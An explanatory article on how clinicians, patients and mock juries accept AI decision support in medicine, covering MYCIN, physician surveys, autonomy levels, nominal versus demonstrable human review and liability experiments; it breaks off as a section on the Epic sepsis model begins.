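# Clinical acceptance of AI decision support and the role of human oversight

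## Decision support, acceptance and oversight explained

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient to help them decide on diagnosis, treatment or monitoring. In the 1970s, programs could already choose antibiotics and diagnose abdominal pain about as well as specialists, but few hospitals adopted them. Current systems range from a one-line warning about combining two drugs to AI that adjusts a treatment by itself. Doctors and regulators often require that a person oversee such software. Whether this requirement increases acceptance of the tools is a separate question from whether it protects patients.

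### One patient, four kinds of software

A woman of 70 who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, comes to hospital with a cough and a fever. Her doctor starts to prescribe the antibiotic co-trimoxazole. The screen displays a warning that this combination raises the risk of bleeding. The doctor picks another drug.

That message is a rule-based prompt, the simplest kind of decision support. Someone wrote a rule that ordering one drug for a patient who takes the other should trigger a warning, and anyone can read that rule. *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026) is a Los Angeles Times opinion article by an emergency physician who had joined a medical AI company. It cites this kind of warning as the textbook example of software that US regulators leave outside their device rules.

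Predictive alerts come from a model trained on the records of past patients. The model uses a patient's pulse, temperature and blood results to estimate the probability that they will deteriorate, and a nurse gets an alert if that probability crosses a threshold. The model's sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous infection, and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 40 of the 50 infected patients, but also 95 of the 950 without the infection, so only 40 of its 135 alerts (about 30%) are correct. The rarer the condition, the smaller this share becomes. Staff who see mostly false alarms start to ignore all alerts,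 which is called alert fatigue.

An image reader would mark a suspicious patch on the woman's chest X-ray, or sort the X-ray as normal or abnormal. A language-model adviser uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. The doctor can describe the case and ask what she might have missed. She can ask a huge range of questions, but the answers don't come from written rules, and good prose can make a bad answer hard to spot. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) cites research in which both patients and clinicians overrated confident, well-phrased answers.

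### MYCIN and the Leeds program

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to choose antibiotics before the laboratory had identified the microbe. The doctor answered the program's questions, and it applied rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. It could show its reasoning on request.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, gave summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases to the MYCIN program, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. They also included the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside experts then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one prescriber was a program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 62.5% for the best of them. MYCIN never failed to cover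 a treatable microbe, which the student did three times. MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases chosen for difficulty are weak evidence of how it would perform on an ordinary ward. Still, its results were close enough to the specialists' that a trial in the clinic was surely justified.

MYCIN never entered routine care, and its builders explain why in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. Medical collaborators were leaving, funding was hard to find, and the team had grown more interested in other computer science problems. The main reason, though, was that they expected doctors to reject it. Most physicians seemed content with their own choice of antibiotics. Anyone who did want advice would have had to find a terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy,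 a consultation could take half an hour or an hour. Active work on MYCIN ended in late 1978, and new antibiotics soon made its knowledge obsolete.

Oversight plays no part in this account. A doctor would have overseen MYCIN's advice for every patient, but that did not make the program worth an hour of the doctor's time. The explanation is the builders' own judgement, which they never tested on a ward, but they acted on it in their next program, ONCOCIN, which advised on cancer chemotherapy and replaced a paper form that doctors already had to complete. It took five to seven minutes at the terminal and went into limited use in a Stanford clinic in May 1981.

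In Leeds, the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. It used Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities. The program started with how common each disease was among such patients, then raised or lowered that probability according to how often people with the disease had the patient's symptoms. In a 1971 trial with 304 patients, the program's leading diagnosis matched the final diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician on the case.

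The doctors also improved during the trial. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks found that the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then drifted back towards the old level after the trial closed in August 1972. They suggested that constant feedback and the discipline of recording findings for a computer had helped in the short term.

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), a much larger trial, partly supports this. It followed 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors in eight British centres. The first doctor's diagnosis was right in 45.6% of cases before the program was introduced and 65.3% afterwards. In the centres that tested the components separately, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with a structured paper form alone and to 64.8% with the form plus a computer, so more than half the gain came with the form. The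 trial compared one period with an earlier one, so other changes in the hospitals may also have contributed.

### What doctors said they would require

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians what they would demand of a computer adviser. The sample consisted of 85 who had signed up for a course on medical computing and 61 who were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors nearby. They rated 15 possible requirements from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). They rated the ability to explain its advice highest, at 1.42, followed by access at any time and place, at 1.14. They gave a low rating, −0.45, to the requirement that a program never make a wrong diagnosis, and the lowest, −0.80, to the requirement that it become the standard for acceptable practice. They also preferred programs that helped with their work to programs that took it over.

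The sample was local and partly self-selected (only 41% of the doctors approached outside the course replied), so the ranking is more useful than the exact scores. Even the ranking is a poor guide to what happened. MYCIN already met the top demand. Its builders worried most about effort, but the requirement that a program take little effort to learn or use ranked only ninth of the 15. No item covered who should approve the advice, presumably because everyone assumed that the doctor would. The closest item to a demand for oversight was the demand for explanation, because a doctor has little to check without one.

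### Four measures of acceptance

Acceptance is the willingness of a professional, an institution or a patient to see a tool in use. It can be measured by what people say in surveys or by what institutions buy or permit. Uptake is use in practice, which can be measured by how often clinicians consult the tool and how often they follow its advice.

In the British trial, users' approval of the program far exceeded doctors' own use of it. Eight centres installed it, and Adams and colleagues afterwards polled 100 users, of whom 76 replied. Of the users who answered, 94.3% wanted it more widely available. The trial encouraged doctors to consult the program in 7,757 cases. Doctors ran it themselves in only 44.5% of these, and research assistants ran it in a further 29.6%. About three in ten respondents complained that it took too long on a busy shift. None of these figures shows how often a doctor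 changed a diagnosis because of the program.

*Why doctors don't use computers*, an early survey of practising physicians, residents and medical students, found that attitudes significantly affected how much physicians used a hospital information system. But a hospital can also switch on drug warnings for every doctor, only for most of them to dismiss the warnings, and a doctor can consult a chatbot on her own phone every day without anyone's permission.

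How often clinicians follow the AI's advice is the hardest measure to interpret. A high rate of overrides, which are human decisions that depart from the AI's advice, may reflect alert fatigue or good doctors rejecting bad advice. A low rate may reflect excellent advice or automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong.

### Forms of oversight and levels of autonomy

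Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person check, change or stop what an AI system does. The strictest common form is per-case review, in which a qualified person approves each output before it affects the patient. In retrospective review, a qualified person checks all decisions, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect.

Sampling saves labour but can miss rare errors. If one of 1,000 decisions is dangerous and a reviewer reads 50 at random, the chance of finding it is 5%. Any check after the event also comes too late for the patient concerned, and *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for leaders of academic medical centres, warns that failures in systems that act can cascade before anyone notices. A hospital can also monitor the system as a whole, with a team that tracks overall figures such as bleeding rates or the share of patients flagged, and suspends the software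 if they drift. This can reveal a pattern that no single case would show.

*AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a diagram from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), uses the familiar "loop" terms to describe human oversight. A human "in the loop" approves each action beforehand. A human "on the loop" supervises an AI that acts independently, and steps in if needed. When the human is "out of the loop", the AI decides and acts without review.

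How much oversight a tool needs depends on what it is allowed to do. Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels of clinical autonomy, from A0 to A4, in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* describes UpDoc, a system that US regulators cleared in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. A Los Angeles Times article reports that the US government is seeking proposals for AI that would manage heart failure independently.

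| Level | What the software does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Presents information | The screen shows the woman's latest clotting results |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends, and leaves the action to the clinician | MYCIN proposes an antibiotic |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action, and waits for a person to authorise it in that case | Software drafts the prescription and the doctor signs it |
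| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within limits, without approval of the individual case | UpDoc gives a patient an insulin dose within targets and limits that clinicians set |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts as it goes | An AI manages heart failure by itself |

The most important boundary for oversight is between A2 and A3, where a person stops approving each case. A system is autonomous if its output takes effect without case-by-case review, so A3 and A4 both qualify. Liu and Liu assign levels to a particular task and action within a workflow rather than to a product, so the same software could be A2 in one hospital and A3 in another. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose letting the AI act alone on a defined subset of cases within a single service.

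Systems at the upper end are still rare in research. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) used language models to find and sort 8,532 registered trials of medical AI. Only 184 tested semi-autonomous or closed-loop systems, and 68% of those concerned glucose control. In one of the trials under way, an AI adjusts anaesthetic drugs during surgical abortion without an anaesthesiologist taking part in the decision. The AI keeps sedation within a preset range, so it could count as A3 or A4 depending on how much weight one gives that limit.

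A higher level is not necessarily better, and Liu and Liu say that A1 or A2 may remain the right choice. The American Medical Association took a similar position in October 2026. Under its framework, which Kallur summarises in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, an AI should be given clinical authority on the basis of evidence and keep it only if it performs well. Existing rules do not clearly define how oversight should scale with autonomy, according to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*.

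### Demonstrable oversight and nominal review

Two hospitals might use the same A2 software, which drafts prescriptions for a doctor to sign. In one, a doctor signs 60 drafts at the end of a shift, and the record holds only the signatures. In the other, the system logs when the doctor opened each draft, what information was on the screen and what the doctor changed. Every month, a pharmacist there rechecks a random sample against what later happened to the patients.

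The second hospital has demonstrable oversight because it leaves evidence that outsiders can check, including who reviewed each draft, when, what they changed and whether they were right. An inspector could use this evidence to estimate how many bad drafts got past the doctor. The first hospital may have only nominal review, which exists on paper but is too brief or uninformed to catch errors. Its doctor may instead be meticulous, but an inspector could not tell from the signatures. Keeping a good log does not make the reviewer competent, though it may reveal poor reviewing.

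The worry about nominal review is mostly about workload. US and EU regulators and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs, but BMJ Future Health (2026) objects that this rests on the "fragile assumption" that people already at the limits of time and attention can also supervise an algorithm. *Who's really in the loop?*, an article in The Lancet, cites the very large patient loads of clinicians in many low- and middle-income countries, and studies in which clinicians deferred to an algorithm despite conflicting evidence. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, advises that, besides time, reviewers need the authority and the technical means to adapt the system or switch it off.

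### Three claims about oversight

Arguments for human oversight usually include some mix of three claims: that people ask for it, that it increases uptake, and that it makes care safer. Each claim could be true even if the other two are false.

People may ask for a doctor's review because they want someone to answer for a mistake, or because they want to deal with a person. Those preferences are real, but they are not evidence about error rates and don't predict whether doctors will use the tool. A doctor can insist on the final word and then avoid the tool because reviewing its output takes too long. Zabolotnii and colleagues note that professional and legal responsibility obliges physicians to spend considerable time verifying AI-written text, even when the text is good.

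Human review could increase the use of AI decision support without making care safer. A required signature might reassure a hospital's lawyers, but if the signer doesn't really check the output, more patients are exposed to the software's errors with no better protection against them. A slow, careful second check might prevent harm but lead busy clinics to abandon the tool. Review could also make care safer even if no one had asked for it, for instance because patients didn't know the software was being used.

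Some doubt that human review will continue to help. A viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, reported in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, predicts that for cognitive tasks AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors working with AI. Its authors include the chief executive of a health-AI company and a venture capitalist, and their claim is a forecast rather than a trial result. The position is still coherent, and surveys of what people want cannot refute it.

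Claims about preference, uptake and safety therefore need different evidence. Surveys and choice experiments can show what people ask for. Testing uptake requires offering comparable users the same tool with and without human review and counting how often they use it. Testing safety requires comparing errors and patient outcomes with and without review, including any harm from delay and any correct advice that a reviewer overrode.

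## Surveys and experiments on what doctors, patients and juries ask for

### The barriers clinicians name

Clinicians asked why they distrust AI decision support talk more about how well the tool works and how much trouble it causes than about who should approve its output. Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, reviewed 27 studies from 2020 to 2024 and sorted the answers into eight themes. The doctors, nurses and pharmacists in these studies wanted to see how a system reached its advice and to be trained in using it. They wanted it to be accurate, to fit their routine, and to have been shown to work in settings like their own. They worried about legal liability and about care becoming less human. They also wanted to stay in control by adjusting the tool, questioning it and making the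 final decision.

Control is the closest of these to a demand for human oversight, but clinicians tended to describe it as a matter of professional autonomy. In one of the 27 studies, Wang and colleagues interviewed 22 clinicians in China about a diagnostic system called Brilliant Doctor. The clinicians objected to its unexplained recommendations and the clicking it required, and they saw it as a threat to their own decision-making. A hospital could satisfy them by letting doctors ignore the system, which would keep doctors in charge but leave no evidence of whether they had checked its advice.

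It is hard to say which of the eight themes matters most, because sixteen of the studies were purely qualitative and several rested on about ten interviews. What a nurse mentions in an interview about trust may not be what would change her behavior at work. Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025), a rapid review, found that only 35% of its studies defined trust and that no two used the same definition.

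Clinicians' complaints also change with experience. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, grouped 67 papers on hospital systems by how long the system had been running. In the first six months, clinicians complained that they couldn't see how the system worked, lacked instructions and lost time. Between seven and twelve months, they felt more able to use it and began to question the data behind its recommendations. Reports of delayed care and of new errors caused by the system came only from this period. After two to five years, clinicians often described weighing the advice against their own judgement and rejecting it when the two didn't match. After five years, they described ways of working around the system's limits. Poor fit with existing work was an early problem that persisted.

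A survey at launch would therefore record complaints that training might resolve, and miss doubts that users develop only with experience. The evidence for this pattern is indirect, though. Hardly anyone had followed one system over time, so Newton and colleagues compared different systems at different ages. Hospitals may also have switched off the systems that clinicians most disliked before five years had passed, which would have kept those systems out of the five-year studies. Only 13 of the 67 papers concerned purely AI-based systems, while 45 concerned systems built on written rules or guidelines.

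### What American doctors told their association

For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026, a much larger sample than in most of these studies. The headline figure is that 81% reported "any awareness or use" of AI in their practice, but the association's summary describes this as more than 80% who "currently use AI".

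The survey listed 17 uses of AI and asked doctors which of them they had brought into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% picked at least one. The association's figure of 81% also includes the 9% who weren't sure which uses their practice offered. The 72% is the better measure of use, and it compares with 38% in 2023 and 48% in 2024. Reported use has therefore nearly doubled in three years. Part of the rise may come from changes in method, since the 2024 list had only 15 uses and the earlier surveys left out doctors who had not finished the questionnaire.

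Much of this use is research and paperwork rather than advice about a particular patient. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes came next, at 30%. Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12%.

The association also reports that 88% of doctors were at least mildly concerned about losing skills. About 70% were somewhat or very concerned about the skills of today's medical students and residents, while 28% were that concerned about their own. The share worried about their own skills was 35% among doctors with less than ten years in practice and 21% among those with more than thirty. This matters for oversight because a doctor who never learned to read a scan unaided is poorly placed to check software that reads scans.

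When doctors were asked what would help them adopt AI, 88% said it was important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and keep monitoring it. Another important condition, for 86%, was that their practice or hospital and its records supplier guarantee data privacy. Fewer than half cared much whether local leaders recommended the tool or whether other doctors they knew were using it. Most (55%) wanted to be consulted about adopting AI, and another 30% wanted to be responsible for the decision.

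Doctors then ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would raise their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it, with 1 as the most important. Clear rules on liability came first with an average rank of 3.0, and 31% of doctors put them at the top. Monitoring products after they reach the market averaged 3.4, and more oversight of AI medical devices by bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, averaged 3.6. Requirements to tell patients about the use of AI came last, at 4.8. Random ranking would have given every item an average of 4.0, so the preference for liability rules is clear but not overwhelming.

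"Oversight" in this list means regulators supervising products, so a doctor could want more of it in order to do less checking herself. The survey is good evidence that doctors want outside proof that a tool works and want to know who is liable when it fails, but weak evidence that they want to approve every output.

The share of doctors who worry about liability also depends heavily on whom researchers ask. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) pooled four surveys with 275 respondents. The share who raised accountability for a missed diagnosis ranged from 12% to 85% across the surveys. In *Medical Practitioners’ Acceptance and Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), doctors in western China expressed almost no concern about liability. One said that nobody could develop worries about a system they hardly knew. Because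 the results vary this much, we can learn very little about doctors in general from a single small poll, and surveys by companies that sell the software deserve even less weight.

### Explanation as a condition of trust

In 1981, doctors ranked the ability to explain advice above every other requirement for a computer adviser, and clinicians still ask for it. Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026). All 57 rated transparency important or very important. Forty-five (79%) agreed that understanding an AI's output increases their trust, but only 27 (47%) agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

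These percentages are rough because only 57 people responded. The margin of error runs from 67% to 88% for the 79% figure and from 35% to 60% for the 47% figure. The respondents were volunteers from one health system, recruited in early 2025 through email lists, posters, meetings and word of mouth. Only 22 had used AI in clinical practice.

Clinicians' reasons for wanting explanations are more informative than the percentages. Darla and colleagues interviewed 11 clinicians, who described their attitude as "trust, but verify". They wanted to compare the tool's reasoning with their own and to be able to override it. But the survey item measures only whether people expect to trust a system more once they understand it, and a convincing explanation of bad advice could also raise trust. Finding out whether explanations help doctors catch errors requires experiments that include real errors.

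Trust also fell as patients got sicker. Forty-three of the 57 clinicians said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable ward patient, but 27 for a deteriorating one and 25 for a critically ill patient in intensive care. This is consistent with clinicians thinking that the most dangerous decisions need the most human judgement.

The pattern was different when five of the interviewees worked through a case of septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Choosing antibiotics had been the most popular proposed use of AI in the survey, but these five were sceptical of AI advice on the routine early steps, including the choice of antibiotic in an uncomplicated case, because they already had protocols for those. They were more open to it for harder decisions later, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure. Five people are too few to establish which answer is more typical,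 but the contrast shows that a stated preference can depend on whether the question is abstract or about a specific case.

The interviewees also compared mock alerts that suggested a different intravenous fluid. Ten of the 11 preferred an alert that required them to opt in to the change. Although all 11 wanted transparency, eight preferred the version that did not mention AI, partly because they were tired of the term. Each pair of alerts differed in several ways, so the wording may not have determined their choices.

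### What patients trade for a clinician's presence

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025) surveyed patients across six continents. Only 43.6% trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis, and nearly 73% preferred decisions led by a physician, even if these were slightly less accurate. But agreeing with such a statement has no consequences for respondents, and each can interpret "slightly" differently.

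A choice experiment forces people to make trade-offs. Researchers describe two options that differ in several features, ask which one the respondent would take, and then repeat the question with new pairs. Because a computer sets each feature at random, options with a clinician are, on average, the same in every other respect as options without one. If respondents choose the options with a clinician more often, the clinician must be the reason.

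Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment with 3,000 US adults in December 2024. They asked each person to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and going to a medical facility where a booth photographs the rash and an AI model gives an initial diagnosis. The respondent chose between two versions of the visit. In one pair, the first visit had a clinician present and an AI that outperformed specialists, but the AI lacked FDA approval and had been trained mostly on data on wealthy white men. The second had no clinician and an AI about as good as a general practitioner, but the FDA had approved it. Each respondent judged six pairs, for a total of 36,000 hypothetical visits.

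For each feature, the researchers calculated how much it changed the probability that people would choose a visit, averaged over all the other features.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
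| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
| AI trained on representative US data | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious US hospital group | No Mayo certification | +11.1 points |
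| Certification by the local hospital | No local certification | +7.8 points |

Bracic and colleagues found that respondents were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit with a clinician than one without. They write "18.4%", but their estimate is a difference of 0.184 between two probabilities. Respondents chose one visit from each pair, so the average visit had a 50% chance of being chosen. About half the visits had a clinician, so the probabilities were roughly 59% with a clinician and 41% without, a relative increase of about 45%.

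Even this gap understates how often people chose the clinician when only one of the two visits had one. In about half of the pairs, both visits had a clinician or neither did, so the clinician could not affect the choice and the whole gap must come from the other half. In that half, the same arithmetic implies that people chose the visit with the clinician about 68% of the time. The rest of the time, they presumably preferred something else about the other visit.

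The researchers conclude that accuracy mattered most, and the table supports this, but the size of the effect depends on the range of accuracy being compared. The 32.5-point figure comes from a comparison with an AI that is worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would knowingly buy. Going from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one that beats specialists adds only 13.4 points, less than the clinician adds. Patients seem more willing to give up a clinician to avoid a bad AI than to get a better version of an adequate one.

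It is unclear what respondents thought the clinician would do. Bracic and colleagues treat the clinician as a stand-in for human oversight, but they described the clinician to respondents only as "present during the visit". Respondents may have pictured a doctor who checks the AI's diagnosis, or just someone to talk to. Nicholson Price, a co-author, warned in the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* (2026) that health systems should not assume clinicians will have the time or skill to oversee AI at each visit. A clinician with neither could still be present, which is the option respondents chose.

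*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) tested how different facts about an AI device affected people's intention to use it. Telling people that a health professional would oversee the device raised the odds that they would intend to use it by 47%, compared with 59% for high performance and 73% for regulatory approval. (If half of people would have intended to use it anyway, 47% higher odds would bring the share to about 60%.) The margins of error overlap too much to say which fact worked best. People who read about professional oversight were also less likely to say they would need a second opinion. Skipping one is sensible if the oversight is real, but if it is nominal, the patient loses a safeguard without gaining another.

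In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, an experiment on the general population, people preferred AI that worked with humans to AI that worked alone. But the AI's autonomy accounted for at most 1.3% of the variation in their answers, while the traceability of its decisions accounted for up to 4%. Respondents mainly expected AI to be more reliable than existing care. *Constructs Influencing Patient Perceptions of Use of AI in Medical Imaging Analysis* (2026), a systematic review, instead identifies human involvement as central to acceptance. Patients in the reviewed studies often linked that involvement to accountability, because they expected a clinician to remain responsible for the result. The two papers may disagree partly because an experiment that describes only the quality of a diagnosis gives people little reason to think about who is responsible if it is wrong.

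### Blame after a missed diagnosis

*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues, npj Digital Public Health, 2026) describes two studies of how people react when something goes wrong in a patient's care. According to the University of Cambridge, whose researchers led the work, people were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, file a complaint and consider legal action when the adverse event involved AI than when it involved only a human physician.

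The reaction was milder when people saw the physician as working actively with the AI instead of simply relying on it. According to the University of Cambridge, patients felt more comfortable with AI when physicians clearly reviewed, interpreted and validated its recommendations.

This finding comes closest of the stated preferences here to a demand for demonstrable oversight, because people distinguished between a doctor who engaged with the AI's advice and one who merely relied on it. A hospital could benefit from that distinction only if it had evidence of what its doctor had done. The finding concerns blame after harm, so it doesn't show that a more engaged doctor would have prevented the harm.

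Mock juries make a similar distinction. In an experiment described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other he or she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants said the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice.

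Both radiologists made the same mistake and caused the same injury, so the 22-point difference is due entirely to procedure. The design can't show whether participants valued the independent first look or simply the extra effort, because the second radiologist's procedure involved both. A small majority still found the radiologist at fault after two readings.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers tested how disagreeing with AI affects a radiologist's legal liability. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people hypothetical lawsuits over missed abnormalities. In the case of a brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when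 the AI had found it.

The radiologist made the same error each time, and only the comparison changed. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. When both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed, some participants were also told the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of scans it clears that do contain the abnormality. Only a third of them sided with the patient, compared with half of those who weren't given the figure. A hospital that measures and publishes its software's error rates may therefore protect its doctors as well as inform them.

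Jurors also judge doctors by whether they took the AI's advice on treatment. Some legal scholars had argued that malpractice law would deter doctors from following unusual AI recommendations, since courts tend to favour standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this argument with 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The German study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on appointed medical experts instead of juries.

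Every participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

All three groups rated a doctor who accepted standard advice as more reasonable than one who rejected it. Among Americans the averages were 5.45 and 4.74. This comparison mixes two things, because a doctor who rejects the standard dose also gives unusual treatment. It is cleaner to compare doctors who gave the same dose:

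| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, rated by Americans | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard, rated by Americans | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Whichever dose the doctor chose, the doctor's rating was about 0.4 points higher when the AI agreed. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, Americans judged accepting it (5.16) and rejecting it (5.03) about equally reasonable, because the advice conflicted with standard practice. German physicians were more lenient overall, and they rated a doctor who accepted non-standard advice as highly as one who accepted standard advice.

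The penalty is modest, and all these averages are above the midpoint of the scale. Participants rated the doctor's conduct but did not reach a verdict. The American result is also stable, matching what Tobia and colleagues found several years earlier, before chatbots became common. But the experiment used a single cancer case, so it can't show how jurors would react to other decisions, and it tests only what people think after a patient has been harmed.

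A reviewing doctor's oversight is useful only if she sometimes overrules the AI, but given these judgements, overruling it exposes her to liability if she is wrong. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology experiments, argues that radiologists therefore have an incentive not to disagree with the AI, and that this causes unnecessary follow-up tests and anxiety for patients. Rules that make doctors liable for the final decision could thus lead them to agree with the software more often without scrutinising it more closely.

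Doctors may also judge one another for using AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), a Johns Hopkins University study, Yang, Dai and colleagues asked clinicians to rate a fictional physician. The clinicians rated the physician's clinical skill lower when generative AI was the main aid to a decision than when the physician used no AI. The gap was smaller, but remained, when the AI was presented as a way to verify the physician's own judgement. Like the mock jurors, these clinicians thought better of a doctor who had formed a view first. Doctors who expect colleagues to think less of them have a reason not to disclose that they used AI, and people who don't know it was used can't check how the doctor reviewed its output.

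### From stated preference to behaviour

None of these participants had a real rash to treat or a real defendant to judge, so it is unclear how far their answers predict what patients, doctors and jurors would do in practice.

The main difficulty in applying the choice experiment to patients is that respondents knew the AI's accuracy, its approvals and whether a clinician would be there. Bracic and colleagues point out that patients rarely learn this in practice, and may not know that AI is involved. The two visits also cost the same, and the descriptions did not mention waiting times. Someone who prefers a clinician when both visits are available now might well choose the booth if the clinician had no appointments for three months. Since both visits involved AI, the experiment could not show how many people would refuse AI altogether.

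Participants in the online experiments read a short text alone, whereas real jurors hear competing experts, see the injured patient or the family, and argue before they decide. The AI's conclusion could therefore carry more weight in the experiments than in a trial, where the defence would have every reason to bring up the AI's error rate. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, so these judgements would matter mainly by shaping what lawyers and insurers expect juries to do.

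Researchers can check clinicians' answers more directly against hospital computer records of what they do, but they don't often do so. Of the studies of acceptance and use that Newton and colleagues reviewed, 52% used questionnaires and 33% used interviews, but only 19% analysed data from the system. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, reviewed reported uptake and looked for features that might explain it. Newton and colleagues put average uptake in that analysis at 34.2% across 60 study arms, which means clinicians left most of the available decision support unused.

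*Acceptance and barriers pertaining to a general practice decision support system* (Arts, Medlock and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for Dutch general practitioners that was designed to address problems identified in earlier studies. It was meant to be unobtrusive and to respond in real time. General practitioners still made little use of it, and the team used a questionnaire and a focus group to find out why. This is only one system, and its designers may have met clinicians' demands badly, but it suggests that fixing the barriers clinicians name may not be enough to get them to use a system.

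Stated demands can also make acceptance look harder to win than it is. American doctors ranked clear liability rules as the regulatory change that would most increase their trust in AI and their use of it, yet 72% of them were already using AI in some form without those rules. They may apply different standards to different tasks, since many of these uses, such as summarising research, carry less legal risk than a diagnosis. Answers to a question about "AI tools" in general cannot show this difference.

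## Sepsis alerts in US hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three people who die in a US hospital have it, according to a government figure cited in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Antibiotics work best when given early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites a 4% increase in deaths for each hour of delay, and Bayesian Health (2026), which sells a sepsis alert, cites a fall in survival of up to 7.6% an hour. But the early signs, such as fever and confusion, have many other causes, and no single test can confirm or rule out sepsis. Giving antibiotics to everyone who might have it would expose many patients to side effects and encourage resistant bacteria.

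Many hospitals run software that scans each patient's record for signs of sepsis and warns staff. The hospital's computers can log who responded to a warning and when, so these alerts provide evidence of what clinicians do as well as what they say.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

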